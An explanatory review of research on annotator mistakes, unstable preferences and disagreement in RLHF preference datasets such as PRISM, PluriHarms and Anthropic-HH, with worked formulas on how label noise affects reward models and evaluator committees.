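*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies older research on surveys and decisions to preference labels. The oldest idea it uses is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no real preference. The political scientist Philip Converse described it in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

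A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build preferences from whatever the question brings to mind. The preference can be sincere, but another wording might have produced a different one. People choose differently when they hear "90% survival rate" than when they hear "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. An annotator might pick a response because they notice its warm tone first, and on another day reject the same response because they notice its vagueness first.

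A measurement artifact comes from the way a task collects or records answers. If a slider starts at 50 and an annotator forgets to move it, the dataset contains a 50 that nobody meant. Artifacts overlap with slips, since the annotator would withdraw that score. But unlike a stray click, this error can be prevented for everyone by changing the slider.

Annotators can also read the same question differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance. The resulting disagreement looks like a contested preference, and it overlaps with the "different criteria" that Yeh's team found in Anthropic-HH. Researchers can separate the two by asking a more exact question, such as which response is more informative. If the annotators now agree, their earlier disagreement was about what "helpful" meant.

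| Source of the label | Does the annotator have a preference? | What happens on a careful second look |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Yes, but the label records something else | The annotator withdraws the label |
| Contested preference | Yes, and other careful people have the opposite one | The annotator keeps the label |
| Non-attitude | No | The annotator may keep or change the label and doesn't mind which |
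| Constructed preference | Yes, but only since the question came up | The annotator may change the label if something else stands out |
| Measurement artifact | Perhaps, but the task distorts it | The annotator withdraws the label after noticing the distortion |
| Different reading of "helpful" | Yes, about a different quality | The annotator keeps the label |

There is no sharp boundary between non-attitudes and constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model could reasonably learn. An annotator with no preference would pick A about half the time, unless something irrelevant, such as A's position on the screen, influenced the choice.

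### The same greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100

Finding unstable answers requires data in which one person judges the same thing more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets of ratings. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models and scored the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be.

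A language model measured how similar the items were in meaning. The researchers called a person inconsistent on a pair of similar items if their two scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Both figures include pairs that people had good reason to score differently. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. An appendix gives 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 55%, at the same similarity threshold.

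The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered four of those pairs different in substance. In one, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps on pupils. The second was rated 23 points higher on average, and the researchers had expected it to be rated higher. A 15-point gap between one person's ratings of these two prompts is therefore a sensible judgement rather than an inconsistency.

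The other three pairs make the same request in different words, according to the researchers, and are a better test:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

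One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a preference constructed from surface wording, but the person may have misunderstood one of the prompts. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output, which someone who knows little about reactors could mistake for a question about efficiency. If that happened, an explanation might change the rating.

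For a stricter test, the researchers went back to PRISM and kept only the inconsistent pairs with the same prompt, response and model. They sorted the remaining 44 by hand.

| Classification | Pairs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | "Hi there! How can I help you today?", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
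| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% | A response that only repeats the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of the 44 inconsistent pairs, not of all ratings. The researchers selected these pairs because the scores were at least 15 points apart, so the table leaves out everyone who gave a repeated response nearly the same score. It therefore can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, let alone in Anthropic-HH. The sample is also small enough for one person to affect the percentage. The three scores one person gave the greeting, for example, form three pairs, all more than 15 points apart.

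Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the inconsistencies largely by content, classifying one as a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a preference anyone could plausibly hold about the exchange. They put all 18 pairs with greetings, thanks and similar small talk in that category, along with seven of the eight factual pairs. This strong association between content and category follows largely from the rule, though they treat it as support for their categories. An accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache, rated 89 and 15, also counts as a non-attitude. Most people prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones, so a misreading or a misplaced slider seems at least as likely a cause.

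The slider could explain other cases too. Kirk and colleagues report spikes in scores at both ends of the slider and at 50, where people hadn't moved it. At least four of the examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish, including the greeting, contain a score of exactly 50. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, both responses came from the same model, which can easily give the same reply to "Hello" twice. Some of the repeated ratings may therefore come from one screen, on which a person moved one slider and ignored the other. The person may still have had no preference about the greeting, but the score of 50 would be an artifact of the unmoved slider.

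### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that when they filtered out the inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

"Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings:

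inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random set of the same size

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings were no more alike within a theme than across unrelated prompts. Most people scored below 1, so their ratings had some structure.

But prompts on one theme should get different ratings. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to range from harmless requests to plainly dangerous ones. Suppose five prompts about guns range from a question about the law to a request for help with smuggling. One person rates them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95, and another rates all five 90. If their ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, the first person counts as less consistent by this ratio, even though they drew finer distinctions.

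Someone who rates everything on a sensitive theme as dangerous will have a high average and a low ratio, without having more stable preferences than anyone else. This could also explain why the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues instead conclude that inconsistency biases judgements of harm towards permissiveness.

The 18.6% figure is hard to reconstruct. According to the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with draws from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two. If it does, removing the less consistent half changed the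 verdict on 11.3% of prompts.

Even that rate probably wouldn't hold for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, where a small shift can reverse a majority. The experiment shows that the choice of annotators affects verdicts on such prompts, but not that the more consistent half gives better verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

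These results also don't transfer directly to Anthropic-HH, because they concern ratings and Anthropic-HH contains picks. A person's picks can be stable even when their ratings are not. Someone whose sense of the scale drifts might rate two responses 80 and 70 one day and 50 and 40 the next, but would pick the same response both times. However, an annotator with no preference between two nearly identical greetings has even less basis for a forced choice than for a rating.

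### Inattention, noise and averages

Inattention is the simplest alternative explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases sensibly. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed any of three checks, and the rest rated plainly harmful prompts 92 on average and plainly harmless ones 7. This rules out annotators who ignored the task altogether, but three checks in a session with a median length of 65 minutes would mostly miss lapses in attention. The checks also don't cover the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues classified by hand as non-attitudes, which all come from PRISM. Inattention remains a serious alternative explanation in PRISM, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves use it to explain why someone gave 47 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

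A different objection is that developers already have statistical models of noise and could extend them, for example by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Suppose that a share n of picks are coin tosses by people with no preference, and that everyone else picks response A with probability p. The share of recorded picks for A is then

n/2 + (1 − n)p

If annotators choose as if by coin toss for 30% of picks (n = 0.3) and otherwise pick A 90% of the time (p = 0.9), A gets 78% of the picks. Accidentally reversing 15% of all picks would also give 78%. The two formulas always match when the rate of accidents is half the rate of coin tosses, because about half of coin tosses land on the response the annotator would have picked anyway.

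A noise model can therefore account for coin tosses as easily as slips if it only has to predict picks. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the causes need different treatment, and the formula supports them. A developer would want to correct a slip and discard a coin toss, but the overall share of picks can't separate the two. Their other response, that the noise leans in a permissive direction, is weaker because it depends on the inconsistency ratio.

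Others expect random answers to average out in large datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that averaging won't remove errors that push in one direction. Their three pairs of equivalent prompts give some support to each side. More than a fifth of people rated the two app prompts over 30 points apart, but these differences mostly cancelled out, and the averages differed by only 1.1 points. For the reactor prompts, the averages still differed by 15 points across 91 people, which reflects either a shared effect of wording or a real difference between the prompts.

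### Defending a pick that someone else made up

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used Anthropic-HH to test how firmly people hold their preferences. Fifty crowdworkers each judged 20 comparisons. After some choices, the next page showed the response the worker had chosen and asked for a justification. Four times per person, it secretly showed the other response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

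The workers failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One worker had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

People with strong preferences would presumably notice a swap more often, so the result suggests that many of these picks reflected weak preferences. But the workers no longer saw the two responses side by side, so some may have had a reason for their original pick and failed to recognise that the text had changed. Some justifications still matched the original pick. Other workers may have noticed the swap without saying so, since nine who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% is not an error rate for Anthropic-HH, because ordinary annotation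 doesn't swap anyone's pick.

The workers' picks matched the existing Anthropic-HH labels only 56.1% of the time, which may matter more than the experiment's more dramatic result. Random choices would match 50% of the time. However, the agreement rate alone doesn't show why people differ.

### When the form of the question changes the answer

If people construct preferences while answering, rating two responses separately and comparing them directly could favor different responses. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found early evidence of this with responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model of that period. Human annotators scored responses from 1 to 7 and also compared them in pairs. On 500 pairs, the two methods gave different results 58% of the time.

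Most of these mismatches were not necessarily reversals. "Equal" was a separate answer, so a pair counted as a mismatch if both responses got a 6 and an annotator then slightly preferred one. Still, Bansal and colleagues noticed that, in the mismatches, annotators tended to rate denser responses higher but favour accuracy when they compared two responses directly, perhaps because seeing an alternative makes an error easier to spot.

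The feedback format also affected which chatbot looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of several Alpaca responses. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the comparison-based system led plain Alpaca by 11.2 points and the rating-based system led it by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who collects and tests preferences in the same format could therefore overestimate how much the chatbot has improved.

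Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran a closer test on 720 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. They recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course. Each annotator rated responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Two people judged each item. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

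Annotators' ratings implied the same preference as their own direct comparisons in only 60% of cases. In 28%, they had a preference in one format but not the other, and in the remaining 12% they reversed their preference. Many of the changes therefore came from weak preferences that appeared or vanished with the format, as one would expect if people form them on the spot.

Neither ratings nor comparisons produced clearly better agreement between annotators, with weighted kappas of 0.48 and 0.43 respectively. Dsouza and Kovatchev therefore found no support for the common belief that comparisons give more reliable data.

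Annotators also disagreed on different items in the two formats. The researchers called an item ambiguous if its two annotators were at least three points apart, either on the rating scale or on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

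The overlap is low partly because the two formats measure different things. If one annotator gives both responses a 5 and another gives both a 1, they disagree about quality but can agree that neither response is better. About 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons were ambiguous, and random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 0.11. The actual overlap is more than twice that, so some items do seem to divide people in both formats.

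The experiment also lacks a baseline, because each annotator used each format only once. Some annotators who changed their preference between ratings and comparisons might also have changed it when given the same comparison twice, as participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often did.

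## How mistakes are told apart from disagreement

Votes alone can't separate mistakes from disagreement. Suppose that 70% of annotators pick response A over response B. Perhaps everyone prefers A and accidents reverse 30% of the picks. Or perhaps 70% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. Under both explanations, two annotators chosen at random agree with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

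When 70% of annotators prefer the same response in a pair, asking those annotators to judge the pair again can show whether the split comes from mistakes or from differing tastes. Each annotator would repeat their earlier choice 58% of the time if the split came from independent random mistakes, but every time if it came from tastes. Collecting votes from new annotators would only measure the 70% more precisely.

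### Four explanations for the same votes

Two further explanations also produce a 70% majority:

| What is happening | Votes for A | Two annotators agree | One annotator gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, and accidents reverse 30% of picks | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| 70% prefer A and 30% prefer B | 70% | 58% | 100% |
| Everyone would prefer A, but 30% always misunderstand the task and pick B | 70% | 58% | 100% |
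| 40% prefer A, and 60% have no preference and toss a coin | 70% | 58% | 70% |

A lasting misunderstanding can produce labels as consistent as a real preference does, so repeating the question won't expose it. For example, an annotator who thinks a web link proves that the model looked something up will always choose the response with the link. Telling the annotator that the link is dead might reveal the mistake. Someone who chose the response because of the link would switch, while someone who liked it better for other reasons would not.

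People with no preference are also hard to identify, even though repeated ratings were the main evidence for them in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. If everyone had a settled preference, with about 82% preferring A, and accidents reversed about 18% of picks, annotators would also make the same choice again 70% of the time.

If accidents and tastes are the only causes, two measurements are enough to separate them. As in the earlier formula for accidental mistakes, p is the share of people who really prefer A and e is the share of picks that accidents reverse:

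votes for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

agreement with oneself = (1 − e)² + e²

The second equation gives e, and the first then gives p. Real data rarely fits the equations this well, because the causes of disagreement can interact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the causes of annotator disagreement, separates random from systematic variation. But it notes, for example, that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

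### What happens when people answer twice

The ten people who repeated comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* picked the same response 68% of the time. Under the equations above, mistakes therefore reverse 20% of picks, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the same rate applied to the 70% example, about 83% of people would actually prefer A, and mistakes would account for more than half of the votes for B.

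The 20% probably overstates how often participants reversed their preferences, because switching to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent. Participants repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones: 34 of 46 "much better" picks (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 "slightly better" picks (58.6%). We would expect this if people form weak preferences on the spot, but the sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

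The waiting time also matters, because people may repeat a remembered answer to be consistent if asked again after an hour, and their tastes may have changed after a year. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* waited three days, but Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, report that researchers have no agreed interval. They also cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported asking the same annotators twice. One of the ten researchers they interviewed about annotation did not know whether anyone had ever done so.

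A few projects collect repeat answers to tell mistakes apart from disagreement. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) shows people a scene and asks which of several actions a robot should take. Every participant answers the same 20 scenarios twice, and the researchers estimate noise from how often people contradict themselves. They treat differences between participants as preferences, not errors, so unusual tastes aren't penalized. However, this method misses mistakes when someone misunderstands a scene the same way both times.

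Annotators can also be consistent for a trivial reason, such as always picking the response on the left. Swapping the positions when the pair is shown again would expose this. De Langis and colleagues found no general preference for the first or second response in their Anthropic-HH comparisons, but individuals' opposite habits could cancel out in the average.

### What each kind of evidence detects

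Researchers have other ways to find out why a label is unexpected, each with its own blind spot.

| Evidence | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Several annotators | Slips that most other people don't make | Errors that most people share, and whether a minority is wrong or just different |
| Repeated items | Slips and coin tosses | Lasting misunderstandings |
| Written reasons | Misreadings, false beliefs and different criteria | Causes that the annotator doesn't know about |
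| Fact checks | False claims, including those that fool everyone | Differences in taste, and how much an error should matter |
| A second look by the same person | Slips and careless reading | Mistakes that the person can't recognise |
| Reward model committee | Labels that go against patterns the models have learned | Biases that the models share, and whether an unusual label is a mistake |

Teams still rely heavily on agreement between annotators. Harvey and colleagues object that people can agree because they all misread the instructions the same way. They also cite research in which annotation managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although widespread disagreement more likely meant that the task was unclear or impossible.

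They call a task ambiguous when its instructions leave the answer open, and impossible when the item contains too little information. The San Diego request from Anthropic-HH is close to impossible in this sense, because nobody can tell from it what the tourist enjoys. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting annotators say that an item can't be labelled, which would separate such cases from those with unclear instructions.

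Written reasons are better at exposing a mistake than at ruling one out. If an annotator praises a response for a fact it doesn't contain, something has gone wrong. A sensible reason proves much less, because people can give one for a choice they never made. Wu found that when crowdworkers didn't notice their picks had been swapped, their explanations were no different in length or timing from those for their real picks. Wu also cites a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

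Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used the second look in *VariErr NLI*, though not with chatbot preferences. Four annotators read 500 short texts, each paired with a statement, and judged whether the text made the statement true, false or neither. They could give more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it.

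The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label on an item as an error only if every annotator who gave it failed to uphold their own explanation. Counting each label once per item, the 500 items had 878 labels, of which 129 (15%) were errors. Removing these raised agreement between the annotators from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, but the items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from mistakes, but much of the rest remained after the annotators reviewed their explanations. The researchers also report self-identified errors in 188 items. That is more items than there are erroneous labels, so this count must use a looser definition, probably any explanation that its writer didn't uphold.

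In one item, the text says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement says that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator called the statement false because the text mentions cents, not dollars, but later rejected that explanation, presumably after noticing that the text gives only a lower limit. Two of the three colleagues accepted the explanation, so a vote among them would have kept a label that the annotator had withdrawn.

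The annotators also saw each other's explanations during the second look. This makes the test more informative than repeating the question, but some annotators may have withdrawn labels because a colleague's argument persuaded them. The 15% doesn't apply to Anthropic-HH either, because the researchers drew the items from a collection that had already divided earlier annotators, and because questions about what a text implies have firmer answers than questions about which chatbot response is nicer.

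### Reward models as a standard

A committee of reward models has the same problem as a vote. Models trained on labels from the people in the 70% example would learn to score A above B, whatever the reason for the split, so a committee of eight would reject every label that favours B. Those labels are all mistakes if everyone prefers A, but they are all correct if 30% of people prefer B.

Reward models can also assign a high probability to one response being better when people see no winner. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84% on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and 76% on pairs where most annotators called a tie.

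Agreement among all the reward models is weaker evidence when the models have similar origins. Yeh and colleagues used outside reward models partly because models trained on the dataset under test can absorb its errors. But five of the eight models had Anthropic-HH in their training data, according to the paper's appendix. Six were trained on another dataset, UltraFeedback, and seven started from either Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B.

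The overlap with Anthropic-HH probably hides mistakes more often than it creates false alarms, because training on a wrong label makes a model more likely to predict it. If models trained on a label still predict the opposite preference, the label probably conflicts with many similar labels in the data. Such an unusual label could be a mistake or reflect an uncommon taste.

The overlap with UltraFeedback could create false alarms. Wu notes that fixing a scoring bug in that dataset changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and some of the six models may have trained on the faulty version. Noisy training data can also give separate models the same bias. When Wu randomly swapped half of the labels in Anthropic-HH, leaving no real preference to learn, the reward models trained on them still favoured longer responses, and the correlation between length and score rose from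 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39.

A newer committee wouldn't necessarily be more independent. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench benchmark shared a base model or had very similar training data. Yeh's team chose the eight models in its committee by their RewardBench scores. On the benchmark's hard chat comparisons, these models scored between 51% and 77%, while guessing would score 50%.

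### How many independent votes a committee has

Two studies of language models used as judges estimate how much independent information a panel contains. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and applied the formula

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel had ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, which gives about 3.5 effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found only 2.0 to 2.5 in a panel of nine judges from seven model families.

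Better judges had more correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of the RewardBench comparisons, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes (the "effective votes"). They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups tended to make different errors.

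Hossain and colleagues count a judge as wrong when it disagrees with the reference label. If the label itself is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error, which can inflate the measured correlation between judges' errors. Suppose that 4% of reference labels are wrong and each judge independently makes mistakes on 5% of comparisons. The judges would appear to be right 91.4% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.40, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation for their ten weaker judges. But those judges were right only 63% of the time, so a few wrong labels would make little difference to their error count.

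The eight models in Yeh's committee all rejected the same label about as often as two or three independent models would. It is also unclear from these votes how much of the agreement comes from good models spotting the same obvious mistakes and how much comes from shared bias.

The best evidence for the committee comes from new annotators who reread the comparisons. The more models agreed with a label, the more often these annotators preferred the chosen response and the less often they preferred the rejected one. In one comparison where all eight models disagreed with the label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the rejected response suggests a bed, a pillow and toys. Most people would call this label a mistake, though someone may have enjoyed the joke.

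The new annotators and the models could still share a preference that the crowdworkers lacked. Both also considered helpfulness when comparing responses for harmlessness, which the crowdworkers had not been asked to do. The share of labels that fewer than half of the models agreed with was 39% for harmlessness and 21% for helpfulness. Yeh and colleagues attribute the difference to pairs in which both responses are bad, which reward models can't indicate, but the added attention to helpfulness could also contribute.

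When every model rejects a label, the label may still be right, but it is worth checking again. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to do this.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Experts are a possible alternative to models as the standard for identifying mistakes. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each response pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The groups gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as an answer, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items.

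These reversals don't necessarily mean that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose that all four annotators come from the same population, that nobody calls a tie, and that 82% of people would pick the same response on any given pair. When two annotators agree with each other and the other two also agree, the two couples will still name opposite winners about 9% of the time:

2(0.82²)(0.18²) / (0.82² + 0.18²)² ≈ 0.09

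To show a real difference between the groups, Jha would have to regroup the four annotators into random pairs and find fewer reversals between those pairs than between the original groups. Jha doesn't report that comparison.

Other results suggest a modest difference between experts and crowdworkers. Switching from expert to crowdworker labels changed the six chatbots' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Three language models used as judges also agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Jha couldn't explain why. One untested possibility is that the judges had been trained mostly on crowdworkers' preferences.

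The two experts on a pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time, so their labels are not a reliable answer key. MultiPref's creators had assumed that annotators within a group didn't vary. An expert can correct a crowdworker who believes a false claim, but expertise doesn't settle whether an explanation should be short or detailed. When experts and crowdworkers prefer opposite responses, someone still has to check whether they disagree about a fact or have different tastes.

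Averaging can hide differences between annotators. Both groups' labels ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Jha calculates that switching groups would have a 28% chance of changing the order with six chatbots and an 86% chance with ten, so the matching rankings were partly luck. A reward model learns from individual labels, so a stable ranking is weak evidence about the quality of its training data.

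### Contradictions and differences of degree

Some developers use a logical rule instead of another round of judgements. For *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), researchers labelled each response good, normal or bad and also recorded which response was preferred. If the chosen response was "normal" and the rejected one was "good", the two records contradicted each other, and the researchers removed the pair as an annotation error. If one annotator marked the responses "good" and "normal" and another marked them "good" and "bad", both had put the same response first, so the researchers treated the difference as legitimate disagreement and kept it.

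The researchers found contradictions in fewer than 0.1% of their samples, but more of the labels could be wrong. Someone who is fooled by a false answer will probably both prefer it and rate it highly, which the rule doesn't count as a contradiction. For general prompts, the quality levels came mainly from GPT-4o, and the researchers corrected them where they could check an answer in mathematics or code. A contradiction in these samples may only mean that GPT-4o disagreed with whoever chose the preferred response.

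The rule also covers only disagreement about how much better the chosen response is, and not the most important kind, where two careful people prefer different responses. A contradiction isn't always a mistake either, since some people in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment favoured one response when rating and the other when comparing.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of how often annotators err range from almost never to most of the time:

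| Source | Items examined | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Labels that all eight models rejected and new annotators overturned | Labels coded as mistakes | 64% |
| Yeh and colleagues | Comparisons on which the new annotators disagreed | Labels coded as mistakes | 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pairs on which annotators diverged | Disagreements involving errors in the responses | 14% and 24% |
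| Weber-Genzel and colleagues | Texts that had divided earlier annotators | Labels that nobody who gave them upheld | 15% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Comparisons repeated after three days | Picks that people didn't repeat | 32% |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Pairs with quality levels | Contradictory records | Under 0.1% |

Most of these figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. Yeh's 64% and 2% do measure the same thing, but on comparisons selected in nearly opposite ways. A simple invented dataset of 1,000 comparisons shows how both can be true:

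| Kind of comparison | Number | All eight models reject the label | New annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken label | 80 | 40 | 4 |
| Contested preference | 300 | 24 | 180 |
| Clear and correctly labelled | 620 | 3 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 | 203 |

Mistakes make up 60% of the labels that every model rejects, because models easily detect clear mistakes. Only 2% of the comparisons on which new annotators disagree are mislabeled, because careful readers tend to agree about clear mistakes. Neither figure is a good estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset, which is 8%.

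The overall error rate could also be quite different without changing either figure much. The models in the example catch half of the mistakes, but if they caught 80%, the same 40 rejected mistakes would be out of 50 in the whole dataset, an error rate of 5%. If they caught only 25%, there would be 160 mistakes, a rate of 16%. To measure the rate directly, researchers would need to sample comparisons at random, check the facts, and ask the original annotators to look again.

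## Correcting or removing mistaken labels

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can train with a formula that allows for errors, swap the chosen and rejected responses, delete the comparisons, or ask people to check them again. The best option depends on how the mistakes arise. In the simplest case, mistakes are accidental and equally likely on every comparison.

### What random flips do to the scores

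With P as the share of people who really prefer response A and e as the share of labels that accidents flip, the earlier formula for accidental mistakes simplifies to

share of labels for A = (1 − 2e)P + e

If P is 0.9 and e is 0.2, A gets 74% of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why:

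share of labels for A − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(P − 0.5)

As long as e is below 0.5, both sides have the same sign, so the response most people prefer still gets most of the labels.

Random flips shrink large gaps more than small ones:

| Share who prefer A | Score gap without flips | Score gap with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

When 20% of labels are flipped, no response can get more than 80% of the labels, so the reward gap between two responses can't exceed 1.39. A reward model trained on such labels has trouble distinguishing a response that almost everyone rejects from one that most people reject.

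Wu tested this on Anthropic-HH by randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels and training two reward models on the results. The average score gap halved at 16% swaps for the smaller model and at 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts halving at 19% for pairs on which 90% of people agree and closer to 25% for more even pairs, so its predictions fall between the two results. Accuracy did not fall in step with the gap, which makes sense if swaps shrink gaps without reversing them. A developer who watches only accuracy could therefore miss a lot of noise.

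If e is known, it is easy to correct for the mistaken labels using P = (share − e) / (1 − 2e). But published noise rates vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists 38.97% of Anthropic-HH as noisy, compared with 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with human and AI labels. The first figure can't be a rate of random flips. If random flips had affected 39% of the labels, no reward model could correctly predict more than about 61% of them, but one of Anthropic's models correctly predicted between 67% and 74%.

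### When flips depend on the content

Accidental labeling mistakes are probably more common on some comparisons than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more noise. Uneven error rates can reverse the order of two responses even if fewer than half of the labels on every pair are wrong.

Suppose 80% of people prefer a long, thorough answer to a mediocre one, and 70% prefer a short, decent answer to the same mediocre one. The long answer is tiring to read, so annotators mistakenly flip 30% of the labels on the first pair, but only 5% on the second.

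| Answer compared with the mediocre one | True preference | True score gap | Flip rate | Share of labels | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, thorough answer | 80% | 1.39 | 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| Short, decent answer | 70% | 0.85 | 5% | 68% | 0.75 |

The reward model ends up scoring the short answer above the long one, which is the wrong way round.

Mistakes that favour one side can also reverse the order within a single pair. Suppose 70% of people would prefer an honest "I don't know" to a fluent invention if they noticed it was invented. If 40% of them don't notice and pick the invention, while 5% of the remaining people pick the honest answer by mistake, the honest answer gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 43.5% of the labels. The invention gets the majority, although only 29.5% of all labels are wrong.

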